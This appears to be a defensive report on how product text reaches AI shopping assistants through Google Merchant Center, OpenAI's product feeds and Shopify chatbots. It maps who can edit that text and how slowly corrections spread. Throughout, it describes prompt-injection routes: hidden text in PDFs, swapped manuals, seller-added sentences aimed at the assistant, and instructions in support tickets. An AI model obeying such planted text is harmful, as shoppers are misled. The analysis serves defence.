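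Google also launched the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents exchange information with a shop's systems, for example to find products or complete a purchase. It has changed little for product text so far, since Merchant Center remains, according to Google, the central hub for product data. But the protocol lets shoppers pay participating shops inside AI Mode or Gemini, without visiting the shop's website. A shopper who gets a wrong answer about a kettle may therefore buy it without ever seeing the correct information on the shop's page.

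### The six conversational attributes

Google has documented six of the promised fields. Search Engine Roundtable, a search news site, lists them in its report on the May launch, and feed companies have published the formats.

| Attribute | What the merchant supplies | Maximum per product | Room for arbitrary sentences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Questions about the product, with answers | 30 pairs | Yes |
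| Document link | Web addresses of PDF files | 5 files | Yes, inside the files |
| Related product | Another product's ID or barcode number, and one of six relationships | 30 products | No |
| Item group title | A shared name for all versions of a product | 1 title | Some |
| Variant option | Names and values such as "color: black" | 30 pairs | Some |
| Popularity rank | A number from 0 to 100 | 1 number | No |

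Merchants can enter false values even in fields that can't hold an instruction, such as popularity rank. A rank of 95.5 means that the product outsells 95.5% of the merchant's own range, and Productsup tells merchants to calculate it from their own business data. In a catalog of 1,000 products, only about 45 can truthfully have a rank that high, so Google could notice if a merchant gave one to 300. It would have a harder time noticing if the merchant gave high ranks to only about 45 products but chose the ones it most wanted to clear from the warehouse rather than its best sellers.

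### Questions and answers

Apart from the linked documents, the question-and-answer field holds the most text of the six fields. Google's *Question and answer [question_and_answer]* allows 1,000 characters for each question, 1,000 for each answer, and 10,000 in total for all of a product's pairs. A merchant can submit five pairs at full length, or 30 pairs that average 333 characters.

Google describes the content as "user-, merchant-, and manufacturer-authored". Each pair contains only a question and an answer, with no place to record who wrote it. Merchants must put titles and descriptions created with generative AI in special versions of those fields, but the question-and-answer field has no such version. An answer from Northmoor's engineers therefore looks the same in the record as one copied from a customer's comment or generated by software.

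The questions and answers that merchants supply to Google are likely to draw on both customers' writing and AI tools. Productsup advises merchants to start from support tickets, chat logs and comments in product reviews. Its article *Google introduces 6 conversational attributes in Merchant Center* promotes an AI tool that generates question-and-answer pairs for large catalogs. If a merchant gave support tickets to such a tool, strangers' text would pass through a language model before it reached Google, and an instruction hidden in a ticket could affect what the tool wrote. This risk is an inference from combining Productsup's two suggestions, and Productsup reports no such case.

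Merchants also gain some influence over retrieval by writing the question. If AI Mode searches the question-and-answer pairs with an embedding index, a pair is more likely to be retrieved when its question is worded like the shopper's, and its answer then becomes input to the generator.

Each question-and-answer entry may contain only information about the product, and prices and dates belong in other fields. Merchants should avoid lists of keywords or search terms, and the answers must be correct and informative. The more specific rules for descriptions exclude links to the merchant's store and details about competitors, and Google's *Description [description] and structured description [structured_description]* gives "even better than X" as an example of a comparison to leave out. A comparison in an answer arguably breaks the rule that entries concern only the product, but the question-and-answer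 rules don't mention comparisons.

They don't mention text addressed to AI systems either, although Google could reject an instruction to an assistant because it is not product information. Google recommends that merchants use only ASCII (basic letters, digits and symbols) but accepts Unicode, a much larger set that includes characters that are invisible on screen. Its formatting rules for the field don't require merchants to leave those characters out, although Google may strip them later.

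Google's example for the field is a kettle. The first sample answer refers to five temperature settings but lists only four. The answer is well within the length limit and contains no price, date or keyword list, so only a check of its meaning would find the mistake.

### Manuals that stay on the merchant's server

The document link field accepts links to up to five PDF files per product, each no larger than 50 MB. Google's *Document link [document_link]* suggests user guides, assembly instructions and package inserts, and says Google will use them mainly in conversational AI to answer detailed questions. The files may contain pictures as well as text. They must be open to the public and to Googlebot, the program that fetches web pages for Google.

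Google asks merchants not to copy a manual's contents into the question-and-answer field, because it will extract the questions and answers from the manual itself. Google's software may therefore produce answers about the kettle that nobody at Northmoor has written or read.

Merchants can now supply much more free text for a product than its description alone. The first three rows of the table use Google's character limits. The figure for manuals is an example, based on 24 pages per manual and 2,000 characters per page.

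| Text for one product | Characters | Compared with the longest description |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 150 | 3% |
| Description | 5,000 | 100% |
| Questions and answers | 10,000 | 2 times |
| One manual | 48,000 | 9.6 times |
| Five manuals | 240,000 | 48 times |
| All of the above, with five manuals | 255,150 | 51 times |

Without any documents, the three text fields can hold 15,150 characters, about three times as many as the description alone. This total leaves out smaller free-text fields such as the bulleted highlights, which according to Google's *Product highlight [product_highlight]* also help customers find products in AI Mode. The 50 MB limit allows 50 million characters of plain text at one byte per character, as much as 10,000 full-length descriptions. An assistant would read only a small part of this for any one answer, but each extra page adds another passage that it might retrieve.

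Like Greshake and colleagues' web page, a PDF can contain hidden text, so a reviewer who reads a manual on screen may miss words that a program extracts from the file.

The merchant keeps the file and gives Google its address. Google asks for links that are static and do not expire, but it gives no schedule for fetching a file again and describes no new review when the contents change, so what happens after an edit can only be inferred. Suppose Northmoor submits the address of its manual on Monday, and an intruder replaces the file at that address on Friday. The feed is unchanged, so a check triggered by changes to feed data would not run. If Google fetches the file again, the intruder's text could reach AI Mode without anyone submitting it. If Google keeps using Monday's copy, the replacement has no effect, but Northmoor would also have trouble correcting a wrong safety instruction.

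Google could reduce this risk by storing a hash of each document, a short code computed from the file's contents. If anyone edited the file, the hash would be different on the next visit, and Google would know to review the document again.

The file might not be on the merchant's own server. Google requires a landing page to use a domain that the merchant has verified, but for a document it requires that the merchant have the right to share it for marketing and that the address be public. A retailer with permission could apparently link to the manufacturer's copy of a manual. The manufacturer, or someone who broke into its server, could then change text that Google associates with the retailer's product without access to the retailer's account.

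### What Google reviews

Google regularly reviews individual products submitted through feeds, according to its guidance for Shopify users, *Fixing Merchant Center disapprovals for product data quality violations*. Google's *Issues in Merchant Center* says that a problem can arise when the data doesn't match the merchant's website, doesn't follow the specification or violates the Shopping policies.

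Comparing a feed with the merchant's website works best for fields that appear on both. If a merchant adds a sentence to the kettle's description in the feed, the description no longer matches the landing page. The merchant can add the same sentence to the page, but then shoppers can read it. Google's rules for questions and answers don't require them to match the page, and they discourage merchants from repeating what other fields already contain. Merchants who follow this advice may submit answers that appear nowhere on their websites. Google could still find an answer that contradicts the site, but it couldn't use the site to check an answer on a subject the site doesn't mention.

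Feed companies assure merchants that the new fields carry little risk. Productsup writes that submitting them does not affect the approval of existing products, and Sarah B tells GoDataFeed's customers the same. Mergado's *AI Mode attributes in Google Shopping feed (conversational attributes)* also says that including or omitting them does not affect approval. Mergado's *Conversational Attributes in Google Shopping Feeds* adds that Google ignores a badly formatted value.

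Google's own wording is weaker. In the overview that Search Engine Roundtable quotes, Google calls the attributes "completely optional" and says they complement the primary product data. In its instructions for questions and answers and for documents, Google lists what makes an entry valid but does not promise that a product will stay approved if an entry is invalid. It also doesn't mention reviewing the wording before AI Mode uses it, though it may run automatic filters that it doesn't disclose.

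Google can penalize a wrong value even in an optional field. It does not always require a GTIN, the number under a product's barcode, but it will disapprove a product submitted with a wrong one. The feed companies' assurance is most believable for fields that are missing or badly formatted, and it doesn't establish that a merchant can safely submit false answers. If these fields really don't affect approval, then a product's approval is no evidence that anyone has checked its answers or manuals.

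The general penalties are more clearly documented. Most product-level problems affect only the product concerned. Google can also disapprove an entire account over data quality, or suspend it when the data and website break its policies. Disapproved products do not appear in Shopping ads or free listings. An established shop that loses its account could lose thousands of listings, while someone who opened an account last week to promote one product has much less to lose. Google planned to merge its policies for ads and free listings in September 2026, but its *Merchant Center announcements change log* said merchants should not expect additional restrictions as a direct result.

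Google publishes one relevant delay, which is for updating an account's list of problems. A merchant whose data contains promotional text has to remove it and resubmit the data, and the change may then take 24 to 72 hours to appear on that list, according to Google's *How to fix*. This doesn't establish how soon AI Mode stops using the old text or starts using a new answer.

### Who can write to the record

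A merchant's staff can change product data through its Merchant Center account, but large shops often leave much of this work to others. Merchant Center for Agencies, which became available worldwide in 2026, lets an agency manage all its clients from one place. Someone who stole the right agency login might therefore be able to access many merchants' records at once.

A feed tool may let people make edits without logging in to Merchant Center each time. Productsup can host the supplemental file on its own servers, where Google collects it, so anyone who can change the export in Productsup can change what Google receives. Sarah B explains that one rule in GoDataFeed can write the same answer for every product in a catalog. A mistake in such a rule would put a wrong answer in the feed for all of them.

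| Who | What they can change | Do they need access to Merchant Center? |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant's staff | Product data, attribute rules and Business Agent settings | Yes |
| Agency | Product data for its clients | Yes, through the agency's account |
| Feed tool user | The fields that the tool exports | Not for each edit, once the feed is connected |
| Person who controls the document server | The text of linked PDFs | No |
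| Website editor | Pages that Business Agent uses | No |

Merchant Center's login history would not be enough to identify who wrote a bad sentence, because some of these people never log in. Northmoor would also need its feed tool's edit history and copies of its old PDFs, and the agency might have the only copy of the supplemental file.

The same text may also go to other companies' assistants. Google's *Conversational Attributes* encourages merchants to reuse product data they have already prepared for other platforms. If Northmoor keeps its answers in one master file, an error there can reach several assistants, and the platforms will replace the text at different times after Northmoor corrects it.

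## ChatGPT: product feeds sent by merchants and marketplaces

Northmoor could next reuse its master file of product text for ChatGPT. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, accepts product feeds from shops and marketplaces. Each product record holds less free text than Google now allows, but a marketplace can send descriptions written by thousands of sellers through one account.

According to OpenAI's *Submit product feeds*, as it stood on 4 December 2026, ChatGPT can find products through other retail sources and public web pages as well as feeds. Bæk (2025) told shops in October that ChatGPT prioritizes the feed over text scraped from their websites, but OpenAI's instructions don't say this. Correcting the feed may therefore not be enough to correct an answer.

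### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

The product feed is part of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open specification for purchases that involve AI agents. SourceForge, a site that hosts software projects, lists OpenAI and the payment company Stripe as the protocol's maintainers. It describes three parts: a product feed for finding goods, a checkout interface and a way to pass on payment details. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Changelog* (2025) dates the first release to 29 September 2025.

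OpenAI's *Key concepts* (June 2026 version) describes how a purchase works in ChatGPT. After a shopper chooses a product, ChatGPT sends the choice to the merchant's system, which calculates shipping and tax and returns the total. When the shopper confirms, OpenAI passes the merchant a payment token, which stands in for the card and works only up to a set amount and until a set date. The merchant then either accepts the order and charges the token or declines the order.

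This exchange can catch an outdated price or a sold-out kettle, because the merchant's system supplies the current price and availability. It doesn't check the description against the kettle itself, so it wouldn't catch a false claim about noise.

Most purchases now finish on the merchant's own website. Alhena's *ChatGPT Shopping Product Feed*, a guide from a company that sells AI tools to shops, reports that OpenAI refocused ChatGPT shopping on finding products in March 2026 and let merchants use their own checkout. Shoppers can still buy inside ChatGPT from merchants with a separate integration. A shopper who visits the merchant's page has a chance to notice if it contradicts ChatGPT's answer.

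### Enrolment and delivery

OpenAI has changed the route into ChatGPT several times, and many guides still describe an old one.

| Date of the instructions | Who could send a feed | Delivery | Refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Merchants who signed up with OpenAI | File sent to an agreed address | Updates accepted every 15 minutes |
| July 2026 | Approved partners | File, API or both | Full file once a day, changes through the API |
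| October 2026 | Approved partners | File sent to OpenAI's server | Full file at least once a day |
| December 2026 | Businesses that have verified their identity | Manual upload, file at a web address, or file sent to OpenAI's server | Full files, with no interval given |

The 2025 row comes from a copy of the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Product Feed Spec*, and the July row from OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*. The API lets a merchant's software change individual records without sending the whole catalog. Productsup's *OpenAI Product Feed*, a help page from November 2026, says OpenAI has closed the API for main feeds until at least late 2026. OpenAI's December instructions mention only full files.

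Under those instructions, Northmoor would first claim its business in Business Hub, OpenAI's site for companies, then verify its identity, choose the countries and currencies it sells in, and upload its products. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT, Letting Companies Claim Profiles* reported in November 2026 that Business Hub was open to eligible businesses wherever ChatGPT is available. Shops that use Shopify, a service for building online stores, can connect their stores instead of preparing a file.

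Business Hub also shows a company how often ChatGPT mentions it. As with Google's share-of-voice report, a merchant can reword its listings and see whether the figure changes, although this figure covers the whole business rather than one product. Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon let you talk directly to businesses* notes that claiming a profile does not guarantee more prominence in recommendations.

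Like Amazon's identity checks, this check doesn't establish who wrote the text. If Northmoor leaves its feed at a web address for OpenAI to collect, anyone who can replace the file there can change the records without logging in to Business Hub. If Northmoor instead sends its feed by SFTP, a secure file transfer method, anyone with the SFTP login can do the same. OpenAI lets several brands keep their feeds in one location, so one stolen login might expose more than one brand's feed.

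### From file to index

The 25 October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Overview* asks merchants to start with a sample of about 100 products and then send a full snapshot of their catalog. Merchants can split large catalogs across several files. OpenAI's software waits until the files stop changing for a short time, then processes all of them and matches each product to its earlier record by ID.

According to the 2025 specification, OpenAI then validates the records and indexes them for retrieval and ranking. OpenAI doesn't publish how long these steps take. With one upload a day, an edit that just misses the file takes almost 24 hours just to reach OpenAI.

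If a merchant finds a hostile sentence in a product's description and deletes the product from its feed, the sentence could stay in use for up to 14 days. OpenAI keeps the last processed record of a missing product for that long so that products don't vanish when part of an upload arrives late. Correcting the description or marking the product as ineligible for search is faster, because either change takes effect when OpenAI processes the next snapshot, which could be within about a day.

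Alhena describes a second upload path, for files in Google's format. OpenAI must approve its use for each feed. On that path, the search setting has no effect and every accepted product is eligible for search. So a merchant would have to overwrite any bad text or wait for the record to expire.

### Fields and who can vouch for them

The 24 November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Product feed schema* requires nine basic fields, plus the seller's country and the countries where the product is for sale. The merchant supplies every value. The fields differ mainly in whether they can hold a sentence and whether anyone else could confirm what the merchant enters.

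| Field | Room for a sentence? | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Item ID | Little | The merchant's own catalog |
| Title | Yes, up to about 150 characters | The product page or the packaging |
| Description | Yes, up to about 5,000 characters | A data sheet or a test, for each claim |
| Product page address | Little | A visit to the page |
| Brand | Some | The packaging or a trademark register |
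| Seller name | Some | The account or the marketplace's records |
| Main image address | Little, though the picture may contain words | A look at the picture |
| Availability | No, one of five fixed values | The merchant's stock system |
| Price | No | The checkout |

Several optional fields, including material, colour and the names of a product's options, also accept short text. A seller could fit a few words aimed at a model into them, but the description has far more room.

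OpenAI asks for factual descriptions in plain text and advises merchants to "aim for" the two length limits. A guide by Greg Zakowicz from late 2025 listed the same figures as maximums. In July 2026, OpenAI also had optional description fields for HTML and Markdown, two formats for styled text. Words are easier to hide from human readers in HTML than in plain text.

A product is eligible for search unless the merchant switches this off. AdTribes' *Major Update* describes an earlier version of the feed with 15 required fields, including the search setting and the seller's web address. OpenAI has since made both optional. A shop whose software exports every product will now offer all of them to ChatGPT by default, including drafts that haven't been fully checked.

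### Five full-length descriptions

Suppose ChatGPT retrieves five products, each with a full-length title and description, and passes all that text to the model. Each record has 5,150 characters, so the five together have 25,750. The table is based on six characters per word, including the space, and on the same developer's instructions and shopper's question as the kettle example.

| Text in the context | Characters | Words | Share of words |
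|---|---|---|---|
| Titles and descriptions of five products | 25,750 | 4,292 | 91% |
| Developer's instructions | 2,400 | 400 | 9% |
| Shopper's question | 60 | 10 | under 1% |

A single seller could supply about 858 words, more than twice as many as the developer. If Google's question-and-answer field were also filled, five records could hold 75,750 characters, nearly three times as many as without it.

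OpenAI doesn't publish how much of a description ChatGPT reads for one answer. If it read only one 110-word passage for each of five products, sellers would supply 550 of 960 words, or 57%. Selecting passages leaves less room for hostile text, but it doesn't help if the selected passage contains the hostile sentence.

### Checks of form and checks of meaning

OpenAI documents in some detail what happens to badly formed data, and much less about the meaning of a description.

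| Problem in a record | What OpenAI documents |
|---|---|
| Availability missing or not one of the five values | Rejects the row |
| Required field missing, old field name or malformed value | Lists these as common causes of failed ingestion |
| Sale price equal to or above the regular price | Ignores the sale price |
| Invalid address for an extra image | Leaves out the image |
| Colour field says black, option field says blue | Does not resolve the conflict |
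| Description longer than 5,000 characters | Advises against it, with no stated penalty |
| False claim in the description | Holds the merchant responsible |
| Instruction to an assistant in the description | Has no specific rule |

OpenAI warns in the schema that its format guidance does not guarantee that it will reject every invalid value at upload. An upload without errors therefore doesn't show that every value is valid, let alone that the claims are true.

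The 2025 specification says the sample of about 100 products is for checking that OpenAI's software can parse the data, rather than for checking what the text means. The sample would also cover very little of a large catalog. Digiday's *OpenAI makes it easier to run shopping ads in ChatGPT* reported in May 2026 that new partners had to submit 100 products before their full catalog, and quoted an advertising executive's figure of up to a million products per advertiser. For a catalog of a million, the sample is one product in 10,000. The descriptions could also change in the next snapshot.

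OpenAI's July 2026 policy on prohibited products comes closest to a rule about what a seller's text says. It bans weapons, prescription-only medicines and other restricted goods, as well as products that involve deceptive practices. Merchants must ensure that their products and content comply, and OpenAI may remove a product or stop showing a seller in ChatGPT. A false claim about a kettle could count as deceptive, but text telling ChatGPT to recommend an honestly described kettle might not.

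These penalties apply after OpenAI discovers a violation. The upload instructions and the schema don't mention any review of what a description means before it is indexed. OpenAI, like Google, may run filters that it doesn't disclose, but merchants and marketplaces can't rely on them without evidence that they exist and work.

### Reviews and questions leave the feed

The November 2026 schema excludes the text of individual reviews and lists of questions and answers. About reviews, merchants may send only their number and the average rating.

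The 2025 version had a field for questions and answers and another for raw review data, both marked as recommended, according to a December 2025 copy of Zakowicz's tables. Merchants could therefore submit both kinds of text, but the tables don't show whether ChatGPT used it in answers. In June 2026, OpenAI still wrote that recommended attributes such as reviews improve ranking, relevance and user trust.

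The change apparently came in stages. Lengow's *Major Updates to the ChatGPT (OpenAI) Product Feed Specification* (2026), a notice to users of a feed tool, reported on 27 July that the raw review field was gone and a new field called "reviews" had been added. By 24 November, OpenAI's schema excluded review entries altogether. A copy of Productsup's help page from the next day still explained how to format both reviews and questions for OpenAI. Either the page was out of date or some feeds still carried the fields under an arrangement that the public schema doesn't describe.

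OpenAI gives no reason in the schema for excluding review text. Lengow's notice only describes removed fields in general as outdated. The motive may be security, since strangers write the reviews and the merchant could select or alter them before sending them. But OpenAI could equally have wanted smaller files or found that the text added little.

The exclusion closes one route for customers' text. It doesn't stop a merchant from copying questions and answers into the description, and ChatGPT may still find reviews on public web pages.

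The remaining numbers can mislead too. If a product page combines reviews across variations, OpenAI asks merchants to send the combined figures for each variation. If the invented supplement with 12 poor ratings were grouped with an established product, it would enter the feed with 4,012 reviews and an average rating of 4.60. OpenAI tells merchants to group only variations of the same product, but it doesn't describe any check that they do.

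### When a marketplace sends the feed

In a marketplace's feed, OpenAI's schema has one field for the seller that supplies the offer and another for the marketplace where the customer pays. A shopper could then see that Northmoor sells the kettle through Fernway, an invented marketplace with 20,000 sellers.

Adding the marketplace field to a file has no effect unless OpenAI has set up the feed to carry it. Alhena reports that when a merchant sends files in Google's format, OpenAI ignores the seller's name in the file and uses the name under which the merchant registered. If Fernway sent its files this way, all its products would presumably appear under Fernway's name, and OpenAI's records would no longer show which of the 20,000 sellers supplied an offer.

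OpenAI's schema has no field for the author of a description. If Fernway keeps one shared page per product, as Amazon does, a record could name Northmoor as the seller and contain a description that Hartley wrote.

OpenAI verifies the identity of the business that uploads the feed, in this case Fernway. Fernway chooses which sellers to admit, which descriptions to accept and when to recheck them. If five of Fernway's products appear in one answer, the model may read text from five sellers OpenAI has never checked. Fernway's listing checks are the only documented checks on what those descriptions mean.

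OpenAI's penalties are also harder to use against a marketplace. If OpenAI removes one product, the seller can put the same sentence in another listing. Blocking one seller works only if Fernway always gives that seller the same name, and blocking Fernway would also remove the goods of 19,999 other sellers.

Suppose Fernway exports its catalog at 2 a.m. each day and its staff review changed listings at 9 a.m. At 11 p.m. on Monday, a seller adds a sentence aimed at the assistant to a product description. Tuesday's export sends it to OpenAI seven hours before anyone at Fernway reads it. Staff delete the sentence on Tuesday morning, but unless they send an extra file, OpenAI doesn't get the corrected description until 2 a.m. on Wednesday, 24 hours after it received the bad version.

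If Fernway's staff instead remove the seller and delete its listings, the products disappear from Wednesday's file, but OpenAI may keep their last descriptions for up to 14 days. To remove the text sooner, Fernway would have to keep sending records for the removed seller's products, with search switched off. Its export software may not be able to do that if it exports only active listings.

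## A shop's own chatbot: the suppliers, apps and staff who can change product text

When a shop runs a chatbot over its own catalog, suppliers and software have often written most of the catalog's text, and many of them can still change it. The shop's staff may still think of all of it as the shop's own text, since the shop doesn't have outside sellers to supervise, unlike Fernway with its 20,000.

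Suppose that Larkfield, an invented kitchenware shop, runs its online store on Shopify and sells Northmoor's kettle. Its record for the kettle might hold 400 words:

| Text | Words | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Title and description | 232 | Northmoor, as the supplier |
| Short summary | 60 | An AI writing app |
| Image descriptions | 45 | Another app |
| Tags | 13 | Larkfield's staff (10) and Shopify's import software (3) |
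| Notes for the chatbot | 50 | Larkfield's staff |

Larkfield's staff wrote 60 of the 400 words, or 15%. A shop that makes its own goods would write a larger share, but a reseller has little reason to rewrite descriptions that its suppliers provide for free.

### Permissions for people and for apps

Shopify gives people and software different kinds of permission. An employee who works on products needs the "Create and edit" permission, which covers creating, editing, importing and publishing them, according to *Users and Permissions Shopify 2.0*, a guide by the consultant Veronica Jeans. Shopify's *Roles* describes a ready-made Merchandiser role with all the store permissions for products, catalogs and content. An outside agency gets collaborator access, which Shopify limits to the parts of the store the merchant grants. The agency works inside the live store, so its saved edits change the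 record the shop is using.

An app is a program that a merchant adds to its store. It needs an access scope for each kind of data it uses, and several scopes cover text that a chatbot may read:

| Scope | What the app can change | Example of an app that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| `write_products` | Products, their versions and the collections they belong to | Supplier import or AI description writer |
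| `write_files` | Images and other files, including image descriptions | Image description tool |
| `write_translations` | Translated text | Translation tool |
| `write_metaobjects` | Custom records that the shop defines | Tool for frequently asked questions |
| `write_content` | Pages and blog posts | Blog editor |
| `write_legal_policies` | Store policies | Policy generator |

Shopify says it restricts scopes for apps that have no legitimate use for the data, but it lets an app request any of these six without prior approval. It generally does require approval before an app can read orders more than 60 days old or staff account details. For product text, the merchant decides whether to approve the scopes when installing the app. The App Store page for Shopify's own Knowledge Base app, for example, lists "Edit custom data" among its permissions. Such a list shows a merchant what kind of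 data an app may edit, but not what the app will write.

A scope also applies across the whole store. EPROLO, a dropshipping company, supplies goods to online shops and ships them directly to the shops' customers. It asks merchants to grant its app the Products permission. A supplier's app needs `write_products` to add its goods to a store, but the same scope would let it rewrite every other supplier's descriptions. The company behind an app also holds credentials for each store that has installed it, and an intruder who stole them could change text in many stores without using an employee's password.

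Larger retailers often keep product text in a product information system, a central database that sends the same record to a website, marketplaces and printed catalogs. Such a system would typically update a Shopify store using the `write_products` permission. The retailer would have to look in the system's edit history to find out who typed a sentence.

Some of the text in that database may come from a data pool. GS1, the organisation that manages barcode numbers, coordinates a network of these pools. A manufacturer publishes a product record in one pool, and subscribing retailers receive it and any later changes. The manufacturer doesn't need any Shopify permission, because the retailer's own system copies the text into the store.

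An AI tool that rewrites descriptions also needs `write_products`, and it usually works from the existing text. If Northmoor's description claims that the kettle boils in 60 seconds, the tool may write "ready in a minute" in the summary. When Northmoor corrects the description, the summary stays wrong until someone edits it or runs the tool again, and a search for "60 seconds" wouldn't find it. An instruction planted in the supplier's text could also affect what the tool writes, as with Amazon's listing tools.

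### From Northmoor's edit to Larkfield's record

Shopify Collective lets one Shopify merchant sell another's products while the supplier ships the orders. If Larkfield imports the kettle this way, a change to Northmoor's description can pass through these steps:

| Step | Does a person normally see the text? | What happens to the wording |
|---|---|---|
| First import | Yes, if staff choose products by hand, though they may not read it all | Collective copies it |
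| Later edit by the supplier | Not at Larkfield | Collective copies it again, if Larkfield has turned this on |
| Storage | Only if someone opens the product | Shopify keeps the new text in the product record |
| Change notification | No | Nothing |
| Re-indexing | No | The chatbot's software may remove formatting, but the sentences remain |
| Field mapping for outside AI channels | Staff can preview a product | The merchant's settings decide which text to use |
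| Retrieval | The shopper sees the answer, and staff may read it later | The model may quote or reword it |

Shopify's *Share and import products* lists the fields that Collective copies, including the title, description, images, category and barcode. Staff can select products themselves or set a policy that imports them "without manual intervention". Even when staff select the products, they may not read the text carefully. Shopify's *Set Collective "Imported products" to "active" within the App* (2024) announced that retailers could make up to 30 imported products active at once.

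A separate setting controls whether a supplier's later edits reach the retailer's shop. When a supplier complained that retailers had to remove and re-add products to get new descriptions, Shopify replied in January 2026 that retailers can choose to sync titles and descriptions continually. This option is off by default, but Shopify suggested that suppliers ask retailers to turn it on.

Unless syncing is on, Larkfield keeps the description it first imported, including any mistakes Northmoor has since corrected. Syncing brings in Northmoor's later edits, and Shopify's developer guide describes no approval step for them.

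Some tools let a shop make this choice for each field. Shipturtle, which copies vendors' products into a merchant's store, has one switch for importing a description and another for overwriting it when the vendor makes changes. Titles, images and tags have their own pairs of switches. Larkfield could use such a tool to accept new photographs automatically while keeping a description its staff approved.

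According to a 2024 version of Shopify's import instructions, a retailer can edit a product's title, description and images after importing it through Collective, so the description may have had several authors. Collective automatically reverses any change the retailer makes to the supplier's price or stock quantity.

Collective adds two tags to each product it manages, one with its own name and one with the supplier's. A chatbot's developer could use these tags to treat supplied products with more caution. But the tags apply to the whole product, so the developer can't tell from them whether Northmoor, an app or Larkfield's staff wrote the current description. An app with `write_products` can also change the tags.

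### How an edit reaches the chatbot's index

When someone edits a product, Shopify can send other software an automatic message, the `products/update` webhook. It can also send this message when a supplier changes the product's text through Collective. Software that receives the message can fetch the new description and replace the old one in its index.

Clearly's *Shopify Setup*, the manual for a chatbot that uses these webhooks, gives the delay as about five seconds. That is the vendor's own figure, measured from when Shopify sends the message rather than when Northmoor saves its edit. Quiz Kit's assistant updates its copy every three days, or sooner if staff start an update.

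Clearly's system can use an edit in an answer so soon after it reaches Shopify that nobody has time to read it first. Any review would have to happen before the text enters the store, unless the chatbot held back changed records. The short delay helps when staff delete a bad sentence, which should leave the index just as quickly. In Quiz Kit's system, a deleted sentence could stay available for up to three days unless someone started an update.

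Clearly removes the HTML from descriptions before indexing them. This removes scripts and layout but keeps the text, and it can also remove the evidence that someone hid some of that text. For example, if a description has 220 words and its formatting hides 20 of them from shoppers, the index could hold all 220, with nothing to distinguish the hidden 20 from the rest.

A chatbot may also keep several copies of the same text. Gorgias' *Manage your product information for AI Agent* describes a customer-service chatbot with three sources of product information: the Shopify catalog, the store's website, and notes that staff enter in Gorgias. Changes to the catalog arrive automatically, but staff have to sync the website again after editing a product page. If Larkfield deletes a false claim from the kettle's description, the claim disappears from the catalog copy but may remain in the website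 copy.

Gorgias also generates question-and-answer pairs from the website, according to its instructions for adding knowledge. After correcting a product page, staff would need to check that the pairs made from the old version had changed too.

### How field mapping changes what assistants receive

Shopify also supplies product text to AI services outside the shop through Shopify Catalog, a collection of product data that selected AI platforms and shopping sites can search. Shopify includes eligible products automatically. A merchant can block individual AI channels but can't withdraw from the Catalog itself.

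Shopify Catalog's settings let each merchant choose the source of the title and description sent to AI channels. The source can be a metafield, a custom field that the shop adds to its product records. The merchant can also combine several sources and add its own text. These choices don't change the online store. Larkfield could show shoppers Northmoor's full description and send AI channels only the 60-word summary from its AI writing app. An employee who checked the product page would then not see the text that the assistants receive.

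If the chosen metafield is empty for a product, Shopify uses the default source, so the description that AI channels receive might come from the AI app for one kettle and from the supplier for the next. Staff can use a product preview to check what Shopify Catalog receives, although Shopify warns that the preview doesn't show exactly how an AI channel will display the data.

Intershop's *Concept* (2026) shows in more detail how software converts a record. Intershop makes software for online stores. One of its components, called a mapper, takes fields from the store's database and writes them into the format for ChatGPT's product feed:

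| In the store | In the converted record | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | Title | The supplier's wording carries over |
| Short or long description | Description | Any sentence in it carries over |
| Manufacturer or, if missing, supplier | Brand | A wholesaler's name may appear as the brand |
| Product is online | In stock | A sold-out kettle still on the website may appear available |
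| No source field | Condition is "new" | A refurbished kettle may appear new |

The last two errors can occur without anyone entering a false statement. The claim comes from a default setting in the software, and a developer would have to change the mapper to correct it for a shop that sells refurbished goods.

Intershop then runs a validator that looks for required entries such as the title, description, price and image address. The documented test checks whether these entries are complete, not what the text means. A shop can have the software leave out incomplete products, or turn that restriction off and send them anyway.

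### Tags, metafields and other text that shoppers rarely see

Shops use some fields, such as tags, to organise products rather than describe them to customers. Larkfield's staff might use one tag to mark the kettle for a spring sale and another to show which warehouse stocks it. Yet Shopify's *Optimizing your products for AI platforms* lists tags, product type, vendor and collections among the details that AI platforms may consider. Among shopping assistants for Shopify stores, Clearly indexes tags, and Angle lists them as data its assistant may use.

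Metafields vary more, because each shop decides what to keep in them. A metafield might hold washing instructions shown on the product page or an internal note about a dispute with the supplier. Tapcart, which builds mobile apps for shops, tells merchants that they must enable access in a metafield's settings before its app can read the field through Shopify's Storefront API, the interface for customer-facing software.

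That setting may not keep the note out of every chatbot. An assistant called Clearly copies the whole catalog through one of Shopify's administrative interfaces and lists metafields among the data it indexes. Quiz Kit also collects metafields. A shop that installs such an assistant should check whether it can exclude individual metafields, because otherwise a customer's question might bring up the internal note. A sentence that an app had written into a field customers never open could come up the same way.

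Alt text describes an image, mainly for people who use screen readers. Syncio, a tool that copies products between stores, warns that its image sync overwrites the receiving store's alt text. An employee could look at a supplier's new photograph and approve it without seeing its alt text.

Some text exists only for assistants. In Gorgias, account owners, administrators and team leads can add product notes for the chatbot, such as extra warranty details. They write these notes in Gorgias, so a search of the Shopify catalog won't find them. The Shopify Knowledge Base app automatically generates answers to common questions about a store, which merchants can customise. The answers are available to AI shopping agents but don't appear directly on the storefront, so customers browsing the store can't easily notice a wrong one.

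| Text | Where shoppers see it | Setting or default that affects its use |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | Often nowhere | Clearly includes them in its index |
| Metafields | Where the store's design displays them | Storefront access is a separate setting, and Clearly and Quiz Kit collect metafields |
| Image descriptions | Mainly through screen readers | Syncio's image sync replaces the shop's own |
| Gorgias product notes | Only in the chatbot's answers | The shop's own staff add them by hand |
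| Knowledge Base answers | Only through assistants | The app generates them automatically |

### Agents that query the shop directly

An outside AI agent can also query Larkfield's catalog without going through Larkfield's chatbot. It can search for products, look them up by ID or request one product's full details. Shopify's *Storefront Catalog MCP* describes the interface for this, which follows the Universal Commerce Protocol that Google also uses. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. Shopify has removed the older search tools that this interface replaced, according to its *Migrate from Storefront MCP*, so guides from before mid-2026 may describe a connection that no longer works.

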